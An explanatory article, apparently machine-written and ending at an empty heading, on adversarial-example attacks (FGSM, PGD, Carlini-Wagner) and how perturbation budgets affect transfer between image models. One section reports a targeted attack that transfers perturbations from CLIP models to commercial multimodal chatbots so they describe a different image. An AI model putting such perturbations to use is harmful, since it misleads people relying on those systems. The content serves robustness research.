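# Does relaxing the norm constraint improve adversarial transferability? Comparing FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks

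## What do the three attacks do, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns photographs. The attacker brightens some pixels and darkens others by a few grey levels, so that a person notices no change but a network that recognised the original mislabels the altered version. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described this effect and also reported that many of the altered images fooled other networks, trained from scratch with a different number of layers, different initial weights or even a training set that shared no images with the first network's.

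An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one it was built against. This matters because an attacker can rarely look inside the target system. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes an attack in which the attacker trains a substitute model, builds adversarial examples against it, and then tries them on the target, about which the attacker may know almost nothing.

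Two claims about transfer are common. The first is that transfer improves when the attacker may change the image more. The second is a ranking of attacks by how well they transfer, often with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) first, projected gradient descent (PGD) second and the Carlini-Wagner attack last. Testing either claim requires careful definitions, because the three attacks treat the size of the change differently and not all researchers measure transfer the same way.

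### Logits, loss and the input gradient

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image, $x$, and returns one raw score per class. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, $Z(x)_i$ is the score, or logit, of class $i$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. Class probabilities depend on the logits only through their differences, so a class whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

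The loss measures how badly the model does on an image $x$ whose true class is $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which is near zero when the model is confident and right and grows as the probability of the true class falls. Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights to adjust the weights and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. This input gradient, $\nabla_x J(x, y)$, holds one number for every pixel value, positive where brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative where darkening it would. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these numbers. For Inception v3, an image classifier that attack researchers have used heavily, there are 268,203 of them, because it takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours.

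Computing the gradient requires the weights, so the attacker makes the image using a model he has, the source model, and then tries it on an unseen one, the victim model. Other names for the source are "surrogate" and "substitute". Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is confusing because "target" also means the class that a targeted attack aims at. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class.

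### How big is a change?

Write the perturbation as $\delta = x' - x$, the list of changes to the $n$ pixel values. Attack researchers measure its size with norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 norm grows with the number of pixel values, $n$, even when each value changes by the same amount. Dividing it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is easier to compare between images of different sizes.

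Here are two perturbations of a toy image with three pixel values, on the usual scale from 0 to 255:

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 16, 16) | 16 | 27.7 | 48 | 16 |
| (16, 2, 2) | 16 | 16.2 | 20 | 9.4 |

The two changes have the same L-infinity norm, but (16, 16, 16) is much larger by every other measure. Most comparisons of attacks fix only the L-infinity norm, so readers can easily mistake this difference in size for a difference between attack methods.

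Papernot and colleagues tried to match perturbation sizes in another way, using the L1 norm to tune their attacks on several kinds of classifier to a similar average magnitude, 11.5%. They could not do this for decision trees, where the perturbations were about a tenth as large. Carlini and Wagner declined to choose the norm that best reflects what a person can see, and said none is a perfect measure of human perception.

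The budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. For images, the norm is nearly always L-infinity. Authors give the budget either in grey levels out of 255 or as a fraction of the full range, so "16" and "0.063" are the same budget.

### FGSM: one full-sized step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, developed FGSM by first considering linear models. If a model's output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w^\top x$, a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the output by $w^\top \delta$. When no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from changing every value by exactly $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The output then rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values.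 This increase grows with $n$, while the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$. Small changes to each of 268,203 values can therefore add up to a large effect, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

A deep network isn't linear, but one can pretend that its loss is linear close to a given image, with the input gradient in the role of the weights. The attack follows directly:

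$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

In FGSM, the attacker computes the input gradient once, at the clean image, keeps only the signs, multiplies them by the budget $\epsilon$ and adds the result to the image in a single step. Every pixel value moves by the full $\epsilon$, except the few where the gradient is exactly zero or the step would leave the valid range of 0 to 255. FGSM perturbations therefore look like (16, 16, 16) with some of the signs flipped, and their RMSE is almost equal to the budget.

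FGSM uses the sign function because it limits the perturbation's L∞ norm. Under an L2 limit, the same linear argument gives $\epsilon \nabla_x J / \|\nabla_x J\|_2$, which changes influential pixels a lot and the rest hardly at all.

The linear picture also gave an early argument that larger perturbations transfer better. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the gradient and a large enough $\epsilon$. If two models trained on the same task have learned similar weights, a step that increases one model's loss will also increase the other's, at least to some extent, and a longer step will increase both further.

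FGSM's linearity assumption is false if taken literally. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into a huge number of regions and are exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a clean image and its FGSM version fall in different regions, and that the path towards the FGSM image crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. A looser version of the assumption may still hold. When Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from clean images to their own adversarial versions, the logit of the target class changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on both of the small datasets they tried. But their perturbations are very short, so this result may not apply to a long FGSM step.

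FGSM is a fairly weak attack against the source model itself. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured an error rate of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) for budgets between 2 and 32, so the model still classified roughly a third of the images correctly. Evaluators now treat FGSM as a quick first check, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats the common criticism that it makes models look safer than they are.

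### I-FGSM and PGD: many small steps

The obvious remedy is to recompute the gradient along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the one large step with a series of small ones:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. After each step, clipping moves any pixel value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit, and any value below 0 or above 255 back to the nearer bound. With $\alpha = 1$ grey level, they ran $\min(\epsilon + 4,\ 1.25\epsilon)$ iterations, or 20 for a budget of 16, so that the image could reach the edge of the permitted region without the experiments requiring too much computation. They called this the basic iterative method, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*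 (2019) lists I-FGSM as another name for it.

PGD is almost the same algorithm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it in the language of constrained optimisation:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside $x + S$ to the nearest point inside. For an L-infinity budget, the allowed region is a box around the image, and projection clips each pixel to the allowed range. For an L2 budget, the region is a ball, and projection shrinks the perturbation to the permitted length. The only substantive difference from I-FGSM is that PGD starts at a random point $x_0$ inside the box instead of at the clean image. Mądry and colleagues trained their network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten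 classes, against PGD with a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2, and tested it with up to twenty steps.

Small steps also give the perturbation a different shape, because pixels can change by different amounts. Suppose the toy image has three pixel values, the budget is 16 and the step is 2. The gradient on the first value stays positive, while the gradients on the other two start positive and change sign after every step. The first value reaches +16 after eight steps, and clipping keeps it there. The other two alternate between +2 and 0, so the perturbation after nine steps is (16, 2, 2). FGSM, with the same budget and first gradient, would return (16, 16, 16). Real networks won't behave this neatly, and how much of its budget an iterative attack uses has to be measured, but the algorithm doesn't require it to use the full budget on every pixel.

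PGD has a reputation as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. The evidence comes from an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The loss ended up at nearly the same value every time, but the perturbations lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. So a source model has a great many perturbations that raise its loss about equally, and the random start determines which one PGD returns. The loss on the source model doesn't show whether they would all raise another model's loss equally. PGD has earned its reputation against models whose gradients the attacker can compute, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark for defences, but this doesn't mean that PGD examples transfer well to other models.

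### Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change that works

The third attack turns the problem around. Carlini and Wagner set no budget. They look for the smallest perturbation that makes the source model output a chosen class $t$. An optimiser can't handle a condition like "the label must be $t$" directly, so they replace it with a penalty and minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\min_w \ \big\|x' - x\big\|_2^2 + c\, f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac12(\tanh(w) + 1)$$

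$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image. The second term uses the logits through $f$, which contains the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit, so $f$ is positive as long as some other class is ahead of the target. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of this penalty on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy, the loss that FGSM and PGD normally use, did worst.

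The hyperbolic tangent formula keeps every pixel of $x'$ in the valid range, 0 to 1, whatever the value of $w$, because $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1. The optimiser can therefore adjust $w$ freely without clipping, which can leave a pixel stuck where the gradient is zero. Afterwards the attacker rounds each value to a whole grey level. Rounding hardly affects an FGSM image, but a Carlini-Wagner perturbation can be so faint that rounding undoes part of it. If that happens, a further search adjusts pixels one at a time until the attack works again.

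The constant $c$ sets how much weight the optimiser gives to fooling the model relative to keeping the change small. If $c$ is too small, the optimiser keeps the change small but never fools the model; on MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary. The best value is usually the smallest that still works, and a binary search finds it by raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success. In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. This requires up to 200,000 gradients for one image, while FGSM needs one.

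The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target class must lead its strongest rival before the penalty $f$ stops falling. With $\kappa = 0$, the setting for Carlini and Wagner's main results, $f$ stops falling once the two classes are level. The distance term then pulls the image back towards the original, so the finished example sits on the edge of the region that the source model labels $t$. With $\kappa = 20$, $f$ keeps falling until the target class leads by 20 logits, which makes it about 485 million times as probable as the runner-up, and the example ends up much deeper inside the region. Carlini and Wagner proposed high values of $\kappa$ as a way to get examples that transfer.

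Logits can differ greatly in scale between networks. In one of Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the logits of an ordinary network had an average L1 norm of 5.8, while those of a network trained with defensive distillation, a defence that inflates logits, averaged 482. A margin of 20 is large relative to the first network's logits but small relative to the second's, so the same $\kappa$ need not mean the same thing on two source models.

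The original attack is targeted. An untargeted version replaces the target with the true class $y$ and reverses the difference, so the penalty becomes $\max(Z(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i,\ -\kappa)$. Carlini and Wagner also built versions for the L-infinity norm and for the number of changed pixels, but "the Carlini-Wagner attack" on its own nearly always means the L2 version.

### Fixed budget or minimum norm

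FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD are all approximate ways to solve one problem, and Carlini-Wagner is an approximate way to solve another:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J(x + \delta, y) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \min_\delta \|\delta\| \ \text{ such that the model misclassifies } x + \delta$$

In a fixed-budget attack, the experimenter chooses the size of the change, and the attack may fail; Kurakin and colleagues point out that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that fools the source model. After fooling that model, a fixed-budget attack keeps raising the loss as far as the budget allows, while a minimum-norm attack with $\kappa = 0$ keeps shrinking the change.

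FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack produce perturbations of very different sizes. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L2 attack needed an average L2 norm of 0.32, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Over 268,203 values, this is an RMSE of about 0.16 grey levels, a hundredth of the RMSE of FGSM with a budget of 16. Comparing the two attacks at their usual settings therefore also means comparing perturbations that differ in size by a factor of one hundred.

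Experimenters can combine parts of these attacks. Running FGSM with larger and larger budgets and keeping the first that succeeds, as Carlini and Wagner did for their own comparison, turns it into a crude minimum-norm attack. Experimenters can also use PGD to minimise the Carlini-Wagner penalty inside a fixed budget. Mądry and colleagues did this and called the attack "CW", or "CW+" for a version with $\kappa = 50$. It has no search over $c$ and no distance term, so it belongs with PGD when comparing perturbation sizes. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone which attack an experimenter ran. With a low $\kappa$, even the PGD version may leave part of its budget unused, because the penalty goes flat once the margin reaches $\kappa$ and the gradient steps stop.

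### Four meanings of "relaxing the constraint"

The most literal way to relax the norm constraint is to give a fixed-budget attack a larger $\epsilon$. The larger box around the image contains every perturbation the smaller one did, so the best one available is at least as effective on the source model. This guarantee doesn't extend to FGSM, which jumps straight to a corner of the box instead of searching for the best perturbation. Once the budget is too large, fooling a classifier also no longer proves anything. Kurakin and colleagues found that raising FGSM's budget towards 128 grey levels made the images unrecognisable to people as well, and they kept their later experiments to 16 or less. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half the full range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which will fool every classifier.

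People also describe raising $\kappa$ in a Carlini-Wagner attack as relaxing the constraint. This is slightly odd, because the attack has no size limit and a higher $\kappa$ makes the condition for success stricter. The perturbation gets larger because the optimiser has to go further to meet that condition. If the resulting examples transfer better, the cause could be their larger perturbations, their higher confidence or both, so the experiment has to separate the two effects.

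An attacker can also change the norm, but whether this loosens the constraint depends on the limit set under the new norm. Every perturbation within an L-infinity limit of 16 has an RMSE of at most 16, so an L2 limit set at that RMSE admits all of them and many more. On an Inception-sized image, the attacker could change over a thousand values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest untouched. An L2 limit of 16 for the whole vector is extremely tight, because it lets a single value change by 16 only if all the others stay the same. A claim that L2 attacks transfer better than L-infinity attacks therefore means very little without both limits.

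Finally, one can drop the norm bound and let the attacker recolour the image, rotate it or paint over it. Something else, usually human judgement or a restriction to certain kinds of edit, must then ensure that the image still shows what it showed before. Otherwise the attacker could submit a photograph of a different object. Carlini-Wagner also has no hard bound, but its distance term keeps the change small.

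### Two ways to count transfer

Kurakin and colleagues defined both common measures of transfer in their large-scale study. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial images that the victim model misclassifies, counting only images that the source model classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. The victim error rate is the share the victim misclassifies out of all the images the attack produced, whether or not they fooled the source.

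Transfer rate and victim error rate can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images that both models classify correctly when clean. A single-step attack fools the source on 600 of them, and 330 of these also fool the victim. Another 40 fool the victim but not the source. The transfer rate is therefore 330 out of 600, or 55%, and the victim error rate is 370 out of 1,000, or 37%. An iterative attack fools the source on all 1,000 images and the victim on 450, so both its rates are 45%, which is below the single-step attack's transfer rate but above its victim error rate.

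The first measure makes a weak attack look better than it is, because it drops the images on which the attack failed, and those are probably the difficult ones. This is a real concern for FGSM, which leaves about a third of the images correctly classified by the source, while the strongest iterative attack in the same study leaves fewer than 1%. Carlini-Wagner fools the source almost every time, so the two measures differ very little for it, excluding images that a model already got wrong when clean.

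The right measure depends on the attacker. An attacker who can choose his images will test them on the source first and send only the ones that work, so the transfer rate measures his chance of success. For an attacker who needs particular images to get through, the relevant figure is the victim error rate, but that rate includes images the victim mislabels even without an attack. The ordinary Inception v3 network in the study labelled 78.4% of clean images correctly, so its error rate was about 22% before any attack. This baseline is the same for every attack, and it makes a useless attack look moderately successful.

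Papernot and colleagues avoid the floor with another definition. They count the inputs whose label from the victim changes when the perturbation is added, so an image that the victim already got wrong, and still gets wrong in the same way, isn't counted. An image that the perturbation accidentally corrects would count as a success. A targeted attack may make the victim output the class that the attacker chose, or some other wrong class. The first is much harder to achieve, so Carlini and Wagner plot the two separately.

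## Does a larger budget make the same attack transfer better?

A linear classifier is the simplest place to see what a larger budget can and can't do. Take two classifiers that each compute a weighted sum of three input values and answer correctly as long as the sum is positive. The source model has weights (2, 1, −1) and the victim has (1, 2, 1). The input (2/3, 0, 1/3) gives both of them a score of 1. (Ignore the limits on valid pixel values here.)

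FGSM looks only at the signs of the source's weights. It subtracts $\epsilon$ from the first two values and adds $\epsilon$ to the third, which changes the scores to

$$\text{source: } 1 - 2\epsilon - \epsilon - \epsilon = 1 - 4\epsilon, \qquad \text{victim: } 1 - \epsilon - 2\epsilon + \epsilon = 1 - 2\epsilon$$

The attack fools the source once $\epsilon$ passes 0.25, but it fools the victim only once $\epsilon$ passes 0.5. An example made with a budget of 0.3 therefore fools the source but doesn't transfer, while one made with a budget of 0.6 does transfer. The victim is no more robust than the source. Its absolute weights also add up to 4, so an attacker who had them could fool it with any budget above 0.25. The transferred attack needs the extra budget to make up for the third value, where the harmful direction differs between the two models.

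A second victim, with weights (1, −1, 1), also gives this input a score of 1. The same perturbation changes its score to $1 - \epsilon + \epsilon + \epsilon = 1 + \epsilon$, so the attack fails at every budget, and a larger budget increases the victim's confidence in the right answer.

In general, if the source has weights $w$ and the victim has weights $v$ and a score of $m$, the attack leaves the victim with

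$$m - \epsilon A, \qquad A = v^\top \mathrm{sign}(w)$$

$A$ measures how well the attack direction computed on the source model works against the victim. If $A$ is positive, the victim fails once the budget exceeds $m/A$; if $A$ is zero or negative, the victim never fails. The budget multiplies $A$, so a larger budget amplifies the direction's existing effect on the victim but can't make a zero or negative $A$ positive.

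Something similar happens with real data. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) reports results on *Indian Pines*, a dataset of farmland images that record many wavelengths per pixel. No examples transferred at a budget of 0.01. The suggested cause is that the source's and victim's gradients pointed in quite different directions, so a small change wasn't enough. Examples did transfer at 0.03, so these victims are more like (1, 2, 1) than (1, −1, 1).

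Even in the linear case, the transfer rate can fall as the budget grows. Suppose one image has a score of 1 on the source and 0.5 on the first victim, and another has scores of 1.8 and 1.5. With a budget of 0.3, only the first image fools the source, and it also fools the victim, so the transfer rate is 100%. With a budget of 0.5, both images fool the source but still only the first fools the victim, so the rate drops to 50%. The attack is no worse than before, but it now fools the source on a harder image, which is added to the denominator.

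### What curved boundaries change

In a deep network, $A$ varies from place to place. Suppose a victim's score along the FGSM direction is $1 - 3\epsilon + 2\epsilon^2$, which factors into $(1-\epsilon)(1-2\epsilon)$. The victim is wrong for budgets between 0.5 and 1 and right again above 1, because the larger step goes past the misclassified region. Curvature can also help the attacker. A score of $1 + \epsilon - 2\epsilon^2$ rises at first, like the second victim's, but turns negative once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1.

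Overshooting occurs even on the source model. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3 with a single step towards the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The model classified 30.8% of the attacked images correctly with a budget of 2, 27.2% with 4 and with 8, and 29.5% with 16. Under the iterative version of the attack, accuracy kept falling as the budget grew, from 23.3% to 5.5%, 1.8% and 0.7% over the same budgets.

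An iterative attack needs either more steps or longer ones to use a larger budget, so "the same attack" is a slightly loose phrase for these methods. Kurakin and colleagues used 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. Most of the recent sweeps use ten steps at every budget and lengthen each step as the budget grows.

### Kurakin's sweep between two Inception networks

The standard evidence that larger budgets help comes from a 2016 study by Kurakin and colleagues. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs using one Inception v3 as the source, then tested the images that fooled it on a second Inception v3 trained from different random weights. The transfer rate rose with the budget for every attack they tried. When the budget rose from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1% in relative terms, and the number that also fooled the second model grew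 by more than 20%. The transfer rate must therefore have grown by at least 18% in relative terms.

This corresponds to the range between 0.25 and 0.5 in the linear example. The attack had already fooled the source model on nearly every image it could, and the additional budget mattered only for the victim. An attacker who measured success only on the source would stop at 8 and conclude that a larger budget doesn't help.

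It was also an easy test of transfer, because the two networks had the same architecture and training data. Their gradients were probably more similar than those of most source and target networks in a real attack.

### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Liu and Wang (2025) tested budgets from 4/255 to 14/255 with ResNet-50 as the source. They compared MI-FGSM with their own method, LI-Boost. MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, so each step follows the accumulated gradients instead of only the latest one. LI-Boost adds an average over 30 copies of the perturbation, each shifted at random by up to six pixels, so that the attack doesn't depend on the exact position of every pixel.

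LI-Boost transferred better than MI-FGSM at every budget, and its lead widened as the budget grew. At 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, it also beat MI-FGSM at the next budget up, so switching methods helped more than adding 2/255 to the budget. The formula above may explain the widening lead, since each additional unit of $\epsilon$ does more damage when a method finds a direction with a larger $A$.

Their averages cover nine models, including the source, which inflates both curves. At their usual budget of 16/255, the averages are 35.6% for MI-FGSM and 47.8% for LI-Boost, or 28.2% and 41.6% without the source. LI-Boost uses thirty times as many gradients per step as MI-FGSM, but the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. When Liu and Wang gave MI-FGSM 300 iterations instead of 10, its success rate against Inception v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%.

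*Season* (2026) tested 8/255 and 16/255 on eight victims with several source models. It used MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM, which randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 4/255 with 16/255 on 500 clean images that all their models classified correctly. They used ResNet-50 as the source and three more modern classifiers, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, as victims. They ran PGD and OPS, a 2025 attack that transforms the input during the search.

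The budget sweep on the most capable victim models comes from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). (An MLLM is a language model that also accepts images.) The attack is targeted, meaning it alters one photograph so that a chatbot describes a different, chosen photograph. The paper builds the perturbation on three versions of CLIP, an openly available image encoder, and tests it on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 100 pairs of photographs.

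| Attack and source | Victims | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, DenseNet-121 | eight classifiers | – | 53.2% | 67.7% | – |
| DI-FGSM, DenseNet-121 | the same eight | – | 64.1% | 78.4% | – |
| PGD, ResNet-50 | three modern classifiers | 2.8% | – | 6.2% | – |
| OPS, ResNet-50 | the same three | 14.3% | – | 71.9% | – |
| Targeted, three CLIP models | three commercial chatbots | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

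Within every row, success rises with the budget. Rows with different victims aren't comparable, because the images and the rules for counting a success also differ.

The improvement varies widely between attacks. Quadrupling the budget raised OPS from 14.3% to 71.9% but raised plain PGD by only 3.4 points. PGD fooled the source model, ResNet-50, on every image at both budgets, so it did find a harmful direction, but that direction had little effect on the other three models.

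In *Season*, doubling the budget raised the average score by 14 to 17 points for each of the three sources, DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and MobileNet-v2. The paper's proposed refinement changed comparable averages by −0.6 to +3.6 points. Giving one attack even a slightly larger budget than its rival could therefore outweigh the effect under study. Switching from MI-FGSM to DI-FGSM raised scores almost as much as doubling the budget. DI-FGSM at 8/255 scored 64.1%, 54.2% and 61.5% from the three sources, while MI-FGSM at 16/255 scored 67.7%, 55.6% and 60.5%.

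The chatbots' curve gains 24, 32 and 20 points with successive doublings of the budget, so it rises most in the middle. A plausible explanation is the linear model, in which each image has its own threshold, $m/A$, and the success rate at a given budget is the share of images whose threshold lies below it. The curve will have this shape if few thresholds are very low, most are middling and some are very high.

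### Where the curves flatten or turn down

Success can't exceed 100%, so a larger budget must eventually stop improving a strong attack. Wang and colleagues show an extreme case with purifiers, which are filters that try to clean an image before a classifier sees it. Their attack transferred from one purifier to others with an average success of 80.4% at 4/255, 98.8% at 8/255 and 100% at 16/255. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which the attacker had access to, and this must have made transfer easier. Success against individual purifiers ranged from 58.0% to 96.2% at 4/255 but was 100% for all of them at 16/255, so the larger budget erased the differences that the experiment was meant to measure.

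*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) likewise found that, on ordinary classifiers, success rose with the budget for every method it compared and nearly saturated at 16/255.

Returns can diminish well before that. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) attacked models that classify EEG recordings of brain activity. A budget of 0.05 lowered the victims' average accuracy by 16.3 points, to 49.4%. Raising the budget to 0.10 lowered accuracy by another 8.0 points, and raising it again to 0.20 lowered accuracy by only 5.5 more.

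A larger budget usually improves transfer on photographs up to about 16/255, but this pattern does not always hold. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that success was almost flat from 2/255 to 32/255. In the malware experiments of *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), FGSM did best at 0.15 and PGD at 0.20.

### Would random noise of the same size do as well?

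A larger budget also lets the attacker damage the image so much that many models misclassify it, and the experimenter will record these errors as transfer. To control for this, the experimenter can randomly shift every pixel value up or down by $\epsilon$, test the noisy images on the same victim models, and subtract the errors caused by noise from those caused by the attack.

One can calculate the answer for a linear victim. Suppose it has $n = 268{,}203$ weights, as many as Inception v3 has inputs, all of the same magnitude $a$. Random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ to the pixel values mostly cancel, so they typically change the score by $\epsilon a\sqrt{n}$, or about $518\,\epsilon a$, and are equally likely to raise or lower it. If an FGSM step instead comes from a source whose weights agree in sign with the victim's on just 50.5% of the pixel values, the agreements outnumber the disagreements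 by 1% of $n$. The score then falls by about $2{,}682\,\epsilon a$, roughly five times the typical effect of random noise.

Real networks aren't linear, but the direction of the result appears to hold. Kurakin and colleagues, citing the 2013 paper that first described adversarial examples, note that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than noisy images, even when the noise is much larger. Their own experiments add indirect support, because training a network on random noise shaped like an FGSM perturbation didn't help it resist FGSM. At a budget of 16, that network classified 32.7% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 36.7% for a network with no such training. But neither result gives the error rate of a modern victim model under random noise of 16/255, which is the number we would want.

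Wang and colleagues think generic damage is a serious problem at 16/255. They argue that a perturbation that disrupts an image's content may lower accuracy across many models even if those models share no weakness. They test this with smaller budgets and with targeted attacks, which are a sensible check because ruining an image is unlikely to make a model predict one particular label. At 16/255, success fell from 71.9% for untargeted attacks to 11.7% for targeted ones with OPS, and from 6.2% to zero with PGD.

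This doesn't show that most of the untargeted success was damage, since hitting a chosen class is much harder even when two models share a weakness. Two results suggest that, for these victims, most of it wasn't. With about 1,000 classes, chance would hit the target roughly 0.1% of the time, so 11.7% is strong evidence of a shared direction. PGD, which could also change every pixel by up to 16 levels, fooled the three victims only 6.2% of the time, so a budget of 16/255 isn't enough by itself to break them. The comparison is imperfect because PGD may use less of its budget than OPS and the two may produce different textures, so a noise test at matched RMSE would still be useful.

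### When does a person see something else?

Damage to the image also matters because an adversarial example is only interesting if the correct label hasn't changed, and an attacker usually wants the tampering to go unnoticed. These limits are separate, because coloured speckle can make it obvious that a photograph of a dog has been altered without making the dog hard to recognise.

People start to notice the perturbation at a much smaller budget, which varies from picture to picture. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which attacks multimodal models, used a budget of 8/255 as a compromise between success and appearance. At that budget the perturbation was barely noticeable in some images and fairly apparent in others. Targeted success was close to zero at 4/255 and much higher at 16/255, and the paper suggests that strong transfer between models may inherently need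 larger patterns. If so, the chatbot sweep's best result of 80% is less alarming than it looks, because it required 32/255, which that study places far above the range usually treated as imperceptible. At 32/255, two neighbouring pixels that began identical can end up 64 grey levels apart, a quarter of the full range.

### From 16/255 towards 8/255 and 4/255

Ceilings, generic damage and visibility are all reasons to use smaller budgets, and some experimenters have done so. Wang and colleagues make 4/255 their main setting for untargeted attacks. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses 4/255 for untargeted attacks, on 31 victims. *Season* reports both 8/255 and 16/255. But Wang and colleagues still describe 16/255 as the common protocol, and it remains the default for Liu and Wang and for the chatbot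 attack.

Keeping the budget at 16/255 makes sense for targeted attacks. Zheng and colleagues use it for their targeted tests, and Wang and colleagues found that at 4/255 the best of seven targeted attacks averaged only 0.3% success, with most at exactly zero. Attacks are hard to rank when they all score near 0% or all score near 100%. The most useful budgets for comparison are those where success rises steeply as the budget grows, and that range depends on the attack's goal and the victim models.

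The ranking of attacks may also depend on the budget. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, three recent attacks, BFA, AWT and MEF, averaged 51.4%, 50.2% and 49.4% at 16/255. At 4/255 the order reversed, with averages of 6.9%, 8.1% and 8.6%. With 500 images, gaps this small could easily be chance, but these results give little reason to assume that a ranking measured at one budget will hold at another.

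## Why were single-step attacks thought to transfer better?

The belief that single-step attacks transfer better comes largely from one 2016 experiment. Kurakin and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights (A and B), an Inception v3 with a different activation function (C), and the newer Inception v4 (D). They used each network in turn as the source, attacked 1,000 random photographs with a budget of 16, and tested the altered photographs on the other three networks.

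They compared three attacks. FGSM took its usual single step. I-FGSM took 20 steps of one grey level each. The iterative least-likely-class method also took 20 such steps, but towards the class that the source model considered least probable for the clean image. With A as the source and B as the victim, the results were:

| Attack | A's error rate | Transfer rate to B | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
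| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The transfer rates appear in the main text of the paper and the victim error rates in an appendix. FGSM's transfer rate is ten points higher than I-FGSM's, but its victim error rate is one point higher, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 images.

FGSM leads in all twelve of the other pairs of networks by both measures, although the pairs share images and networks, so they aren't independent tests. Averaged over the twelve, the transfer rates are 54% for FGSM and 39% for I-FGSM, and the victim error rates are 51% and 46%. So FGSM did have an advantage, but it is about three times as large by transfer rate as by victim error rate.

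### What the filter does to the comparison

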